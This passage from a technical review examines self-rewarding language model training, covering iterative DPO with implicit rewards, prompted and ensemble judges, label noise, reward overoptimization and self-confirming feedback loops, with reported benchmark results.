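The table compares the full method with two alternatives. In one, the same model is prompted to act as a judge and scores each response from 0 to 5. In the other, training continues on the original pairs, and the reference is updated as in the full method. The figures are length-corrected win rates in percent.

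| Model and source of labels | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, implicit reward | 12.69 | 19.03 | 20.71 | 14.02 |
| Zephyr, prompted judge | 12.69 | 15.36 | 14.14 | 13.95 |
| Zephyr, original pairs | 12.69 | 13.40 | 4.58 | – |
| Llama, implicit reward | 18.20 | 25.08 | 27.55 | 20.61 |
| Llama, prompted judge | 18.20 | 20.30 | 21.80 | 16.86 |
| Llama, original pairs | 18.20 | 22.29 | 22.50 | – |

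Two rounds of bootstrapping added 8.02 points for Zephyr and 9.35 for Llama. Further training on the original pairs would have given Llama 4.30 of those points, but it severely degraded Zephyr in the second round. The researchers chose the share of original pairs that scored best on AlpacaEval, which can introduce a small winner's curse. However, the same shares also scored best on Arena-Hard, a separate benchmark of 500 technical queries, and the gains there were also large.

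Self-labels can't contain new information about what people prefer, so the early gains need another explanation. Labeling with the implicit reward repeats the previous round's change, which helps if training on the outside labels moved the policy in the right direction but stopped too early. For example, suppose that $a=0.6$ and $b=0.2$ in Gao and colleagues' formula for the gold reward, and that training on outside labels covers a distance of 2.5 and each self-labeled round adds another 2.5. The gold reward is 1.04 before the first self-labeled round, then 1.39, 1.48 and 1.39 after the first three rounds. Ordinary overoptimization can produce two rounds of improvement followed by a decline, without any feedback from the labels.

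The actual decline was much steeper. In the third round, Zephyr lost 6.69 points and Llama lost 6.94, at least about three quarters of what each had gained. Chen, Liu and colleagues suspect that using the same prompts in every round contributed. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, randomly drew 4,000 prompts for each round and saw no such drop. With labels from the implicit reward, their Mistral-7B model went from 10.66% to 10.43%, 12.52% and 14.15%. That model started without a DPO round and improved more slowly, so it may not have reached its peak.

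### How well the implicit reward ranks new responses

Bootstrapping needs a reward that ranks the policy's new responses correctly, which is harder than ranking responses like those in the training data. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared implicit rewards with explicit reward models, which add a single scoring layer to a language model. They trained both on the same preference data, using Gemma and Mistral models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The two were equally accurate on held-out pairs from the training dataset. On other datasets, the explicit model was more accurate in over 90% of the comparisons, and the implicit reward's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst.

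The difference also appeared in training. Lin, Seto and colleagues ran two rounds of iterative DPO on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model whose length-corrected win rate after ordinary DPO was 10.09%. Labels from the explicit model raised the win rate to 13.86%, compared with 11.13% for labels from the implicit reward.

Zhang and Zhou tested both kinds of model on the task that bootstrapping requires, which is picking the best and worst of several generated responses. Each prompt had 2 to 16 responses, and a gold reward model provided the correct answers. The explicit model was more accurate at every number of candidates, although both models started from the same Pythia checkpoint and learned from the same labels. Its predicted preference probabilities were also closer to the true ones.

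A second test by Zhang and Zhou suggests why. When they flipped labels at random, the implicit model could memorize them, but the explicit model stayed at chance. An implicit reward adds up log-ratios over every token and can adjust the probability of every word in the vocabulary, so it has many more ways to fit an individual label. A model that can memorize random labels will also fit the random errors in real ones. Fitting those errors makes its estimates noisier and increases the winner's curse when a developer picks the best and worst of many responses.

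Chen, Liu and colleagues report the opposite ranking. On 500 pairs of Zephyr's own responses, the implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o 69.8% of the time, compared with 62.4% for an explicit model trained on the same preference data and 65.6% for one trained on 555,000 preferences. But the pairs came from the first bootstrapping dataset, for which the implicit reward had already picked the best and worst of 16 responses. Its reward gaps on these pairs were therefore unusually large, and an estimate tends to order such pairs more reliably than average. This gave the implicit reward an advantage over the other models, yet GPT-4o still disagreed with about 30% of its labels.

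An explicit judge offers no protection if it was trained on poor labels. In another experiment, Zhang and Zhou trained an explicit judge once on the original labels, then used it to label new responses for three rounds. The table shows the win rate (%) against the starting model, as measured by the gold reward.

| Original labels flipped | DPO on the original pairs | Iterative, round 1 | Iterative, round 2 | Iterative, round 3 |
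|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 78.62 | 53.04 | 78.01 | 84.30 |
| 30% | 65.96 | 53.42 | 57.56 | 67.21 |
| 45% | 52.10 | 24.42 | 18.65 | 16.76 |

With 45% of labels flipped, the iterative method made the model much worse than at the start, while plain DPO on the same labels did no harm. Purely random labeling would have left the win rate near 50%, so the judge must have learned to favor some feature that lowers the gold reward. Picking the extreme candidates then selected for that feature.

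One way to find mistaken labels is to compare two judgments from the same model. Zhou and colleagues found that their model's implicit reward and its prompted judgments disagreed on 48 to 52% of pairs, about what chance would produce. Their method trains the two to agree and runs DPO only on pairs where they do. After three rounds it reached 24.92%, compared with 14.15% for the implicit reward alone and 15.91% for an outside reward model. If one judge is right 60% of the time and the other 70%, and their errors are independent, they are right on 78% of the pairs where they agree. Keeping only those pairs does not remove errors that both judges make.

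### Keeping the judge separate from the policy

A developer with a few outside labels can use them to keep a reward model up to date. *D2PO* (Singhal, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) trains a policy with DPO on 16,000 to 64,000 pairs labeled by a separate reward model. At intervals, an outside source labels a small batch of the policy's latest responses, up to 4,000 pairs in total. The reward model learns only from these outside labels, while the policy learns from both kinds. The main experiments used small OPT models and artificial tasks with a known true reward, such as fitting as many different nouns as possible into a short text.

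A reward model trained on 50,000 pairs and never given new labels lost accuracy on most tasks as the policy changed, and at some points it was right only about half the time. The refreshed judge stayed better than chance with far fewer labels. On a task that rewards the use of certain words, the method needed about 100 outside labels to reach a level that otherwise took 300.

Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with two kinds of implicit reward. The first came from a separate DPO model that learned only from outside labels, and it worked about as well as the reward model. The second came from the policy itself, which also trained on its own labels. This version failed to converge on two of the four artificial tasks and did poorly on a third. Both rewards used the same formula, so the second probably failed because training on its own labels corrupted the policy's reward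 estimates, as Singhal and colleagues suggest.

On the fourth task, the policy's own reward gave the best result. The true reward in this task is the difference between the log-probabilities that a larger and a smaller language model assign to a text. An implicit reward has the same form, which may have made the task unusually easy for it.

### Measuring the self-confirming loop

*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studies self-labeling on problems with checkable answers, which makes it possible to measure every error in the reward. The policy writes a group of $G$ solutions to each problem, and the rewards come from agreement among their answers rather than from DPO log-ratios. A hard rule gives a reward of 1 to every solution that reaches the most common answer and 0 to the rest. A soft rule gives each solution a reward equal to the share of the group that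 reached the same answer. As in CoAct, the reward does not depend on the reference policy.

Let $r_i$ be the reward used in training, $r_i^*$ the correct reward (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), and $\tilde r_i$ the reward that the policy's own answers alone would give. The first two measures are

$$\text{noise}=\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}|r_i-r_i^*|,\qquad \text{coupling}=1-\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}|r_i-\tilde r_i|.$$

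The third measure, skew, compares under-reward with over-reward. Let $F_-$ be the total reward withheld from right answers, $F_+$ the total reward given to wrong ones, and $p$ the share of answers that are right. Then

$$\text{skew}=\frac{F_-}{F_+}-\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If errors were equally common among right and wrong answers, the two ratios would match and the skew would be zero. A negative skew means too much over-reward.

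Suppose the policy writes 16 solutions to each of two problems. On the first, 14 are right, and the hard rule makes no mistakes. On the second, ten solutions reach the same wrong answer, four are right, and two reach another wrong answer. The hard rule rewards the ten wrong solutions but not the four right ones, so its noise on this problem is 14/16, or 0.88. The soft rule's noise is 0.59, because it gives some credit to the right answer. Over both problems, the hard rule's ratio of under-reward to over-reward is 4/10, and the ratio of right to wrong answers is 18/14. Subtracting the second ratio from the first gives a skew of −0.89. On the second problem alone the skew would be slightly positive, so the measure makes sense only over many problems.

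Coupling is always 1 when a policy labels only its own answers. With correct rewards, it would be 1 on the first problem and 0.13 on the second. Low coupling is therefore useful only where the policy's most common answer is wrong.

To separate the three effects, Tan and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on arithmetic problems, starting from correct rewards and corrupting them in controlled ways. They first flipped rewards at random to vary the noise. More noise slowed learning and lowered final accuracy, and beyond some level training collapsed. They then held the noise constant and changed the balance of the errors. Rewarding wrong answers lowered final accuracy more than withholding rewards from right ones. Finally, they tied the rewards to the policy's current predictions. A closer tie improved learning where the policy's most common answer was right and strengthened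 the wrong updates where it was not.

The result on over-reward may depend on how accurate the policy already is. The training method, GRPO, reinforces each answer according to how far its reward exceeds the group average. Suppose right answers earn 1 and wrong answers earn 0. If 12 of 16 answers are right, their rewards exceed the average by 3.0 in total. Denying a reward to two right answers reduces the total for all the right answers to 2.5, while rewarding two wrong answers reduces it to 1.5. If only four answers are right, the total is again 3.0 with correct rewards, but under-reward reduces it to 1.5 and over-reward to 2.5. Over-reward would then do the most damage late in training, when most answers are right. Tan and colleagues compared final accuracies, so their result may reflect this late stage.

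This count assumes that errors are scattered, but self-labels concentrate them on one answer. On the second problem above, the hard rule rewards all ten copies of the common mistake and gives the four right answers a below-average score. Training then makes the mistake more common and even more likely to win the next vote. When Tan and colleagues trained the model with ordinary self-rewards, noise grew, over-reward came to dominate, and accuracy stopped improving.

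### Using several policies as the judge

Tan and colleagues' remedy, called RLER, bases the reward on an ensemble of policies, two by default, that each write eight solutions. The method pools the 16 answers and mixes the hard and soft rules, relying more on the hard rule when the ensemble is confident. It also limits how many solutions with the same answer enter training. Each policy trains on a different part of the problem set, which keeps the two from becoming too similar, and a final step merges them into a single model.

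Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on about 17,000 competition problems and tested on six mathematics benchmarks, with eight attempts per problem. The table includes two stronger self-rewarding methods. INTUITOR rewards the policy's confidence, and Co-rewarding takes its labels from reworded questions or a slowly changing copy of the model.

| Source of reward | Average accuracy | Solved at least once in eight attempts |
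|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| Prompted judge | 13.4% | 22.5% |
| Soft rule | 27.1% | 31.6% |
| Hard rule | 33.0% | 47.1% |
| INTUITOR | 33.7% | 48.3% |
| Co-rewarding | 35.3% | 51.2% |
| RLER | 37.5% | 52.8% |
| Verified answers | 38.9% | 55.5% |

RLER scored 2.2 percentage points (6.2% in relative terms) above the best self-rewarding baseline and 1.4 points (3.6%) below training on verified answers. Removing the ensemble hurt performance more than removing any other part.

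The last column shows that self-rewarding raised accuracy mostly by making models more consistent in giving answers they could already find. Every self-rewarded model solved a smaller share of problems at least once than the untrained model did, even when its average accuracy was much higher, because it lost some right answers that had been rare. The effect was strongest under the soft rule, where the gap between average accuracy and the share of problems solved at least once fell from 29.1 points before training to 4.5, so the model was giving nearly the same answer every time. This kind of improvement ends once the policy always gives its most likely answer. The convergence guarantees of Fu and colleagues describe the same concentration on one answer.

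An ensemble reduces errors that differ between its members. Both policies start from the same model, so they probably share many mistakes. When the ensemble's most common answer was wrong, the noise among the solutions selected for training was 50.5%, compared with 65.5% if all solutions had been used. The selection step kept an average of 12.0 of 16 solutions when the most common answer was right and 11.3 when it was wrong, so the amount of training hardly depended on whether the ensemble was correct.

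This remedy would be easy to apply to the implicit reward, since a developer could average several DPO models' scores for the same responses. Measuring whether it worked would be harder, because open-ended responses have no answer key and the developer would need outside judgments to calculate the noise or the skew.

### When winner and loser become too similar

Self-labeling can also stall because the two responses in a pair are no longer clearly different. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for four rounds with labels from its own prompted judgments. GPT-4o-mini independently scored the winning and losing responses, and the gap between their scores shrank ninefold. The model's internal representations of the two responses also became more alike.

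The DPO gradient is proportional to the difference between the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities. Wang and colleagues prove that this difference is at most a constant times the distance between the responses' representations. As the representations converge, the update approaches zero. The constant could differ from pair to pair, so the theorem doesn't establish how quickly this happens.

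The labels also become less reliable. In the earlier normal model, suppose true rewards and errors start with equal spread, so that half of any measured gap is real. If the true gap between the best and worst responses then shrinks ninefold while the errors stay the same, the spread of true rewards must have fallen to 0.29 times that of the errors. Only 8% of a measured gap is then real, and the estimate misorders 41% of random pairs instead of 25%. Sampling more candidates would widen the measured gap, but most of the increase would be error.

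Wang and colleagues restore the contrast between winning and losing responses by using one of the original model's responses as the loser whenever their own judge scores it lowest. They also train a temporary next version of the policy and use its best response as the winner if it scores higher. The original model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 8.73%. Ordinary self-rewarding raised it to 19.92% in four rounds, and changing only the losers raised it to 25.73%. The full method reached 27.94% in two rounds with about the same computation.

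Ordinary self-rewarding still improved in every round on this benchmark, so the shrinking gap only slowed progress. The remedy of pairing new winners with old losers carries a risk, because it resembles the setup in which Roe and colleagues saw traits grow from cycle to cycle. Here, though, a judge has to rank the newer response higher. If that judge shares the policy's bias, it won't prevent the same growth. Replacing it with an outside judge of 13 billion parameters improved both methods.

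### When the judge changes with the policy

*Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence of a harmful loop. They use prompted judgments, not implicit rewards, and measure how often the policy's judgment of its own current answers matches GPT-5's, which they call self-reward fidelity. GPT-5 also rates the quality of the answers.

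On safety questions, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's self-labels started with a fidelity (the share that were correct) of 84.8%, and three rounds of self-rewarding raised its answer quality from 89.9% to 92.2%. The researchers then flipped some of the correct labels. With fidelity lowered to 80.6%, quality rose by only 0.3 points, and at 72.1% it fell by 13.3 points. At 17.0%, quality dropped to 11.6%. Correcting wrong labels instead raised quality to 95.6%.

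A control experiment separates the direct harm of the wrong labels from the harm of the loop. Two versions made the same first update, then one used the updated model as its judge while the other kept the original judge. At 72.1% fidelity, the version with the updated judge lost a further 12.8 points by the third round, and the other lost 0.1. Almost all of this further decline came from letting the judge change along with the policy. At 17.0% fidelity, the further losses were 48.8 points with the updated judge and 6.0 with the original.

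Zhu and colleagues attribute both the early gains and the collapse to the parameters that answering and judging share. A small training step makes the next labels better if the changes that improve answers also improve judgments, but wrong labels can push the parameters in a direction that worsens judgment, which makes the next labels worse. Their proofs cover a single step in each case, so they don't show how many rounds of improvement to expect.

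Keeping the judge fixed only partly solves the problem. In Singhal and colleagues' experiments, a fixed reward model fell to chance level because the policy moved far from the responses that the reward model had learned from. Zhu and colleagues ran only three rounds with a low learning rate, so their policy may never have moved that far. A fixed judge also keeps any errors it started with. When Zhu and colleagues put the training prompts with the least reliable self-labels first, a Qwen model with a fixed judge fell from 86.6% to 79.1% in one round and stayed near that level. The model trained with their own defense, which lets the judge change but weakens the parts of each update that would alter its verdicts on 16 test cases, ended at 81.7%.

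Adversarial changes to the prompts made self-rewarding fail quickly, but a weak model failed without them. Over three ordinary rounds, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's quality fell from 88.6% to 45.4% and its fidelity from 71.8% to 44.4%. With the defense, its quality fell only to 84.4%. The fidelity needed for improvement depends on the model and the task, so no general threshold applies. But a developer could have an outside judge check 400 of the policy's answers in each round. For a fidelity near 80%, this would give an estimate with a standard error of 2 points, which is precise enough to detect a decline like the Llama model's before the final round.
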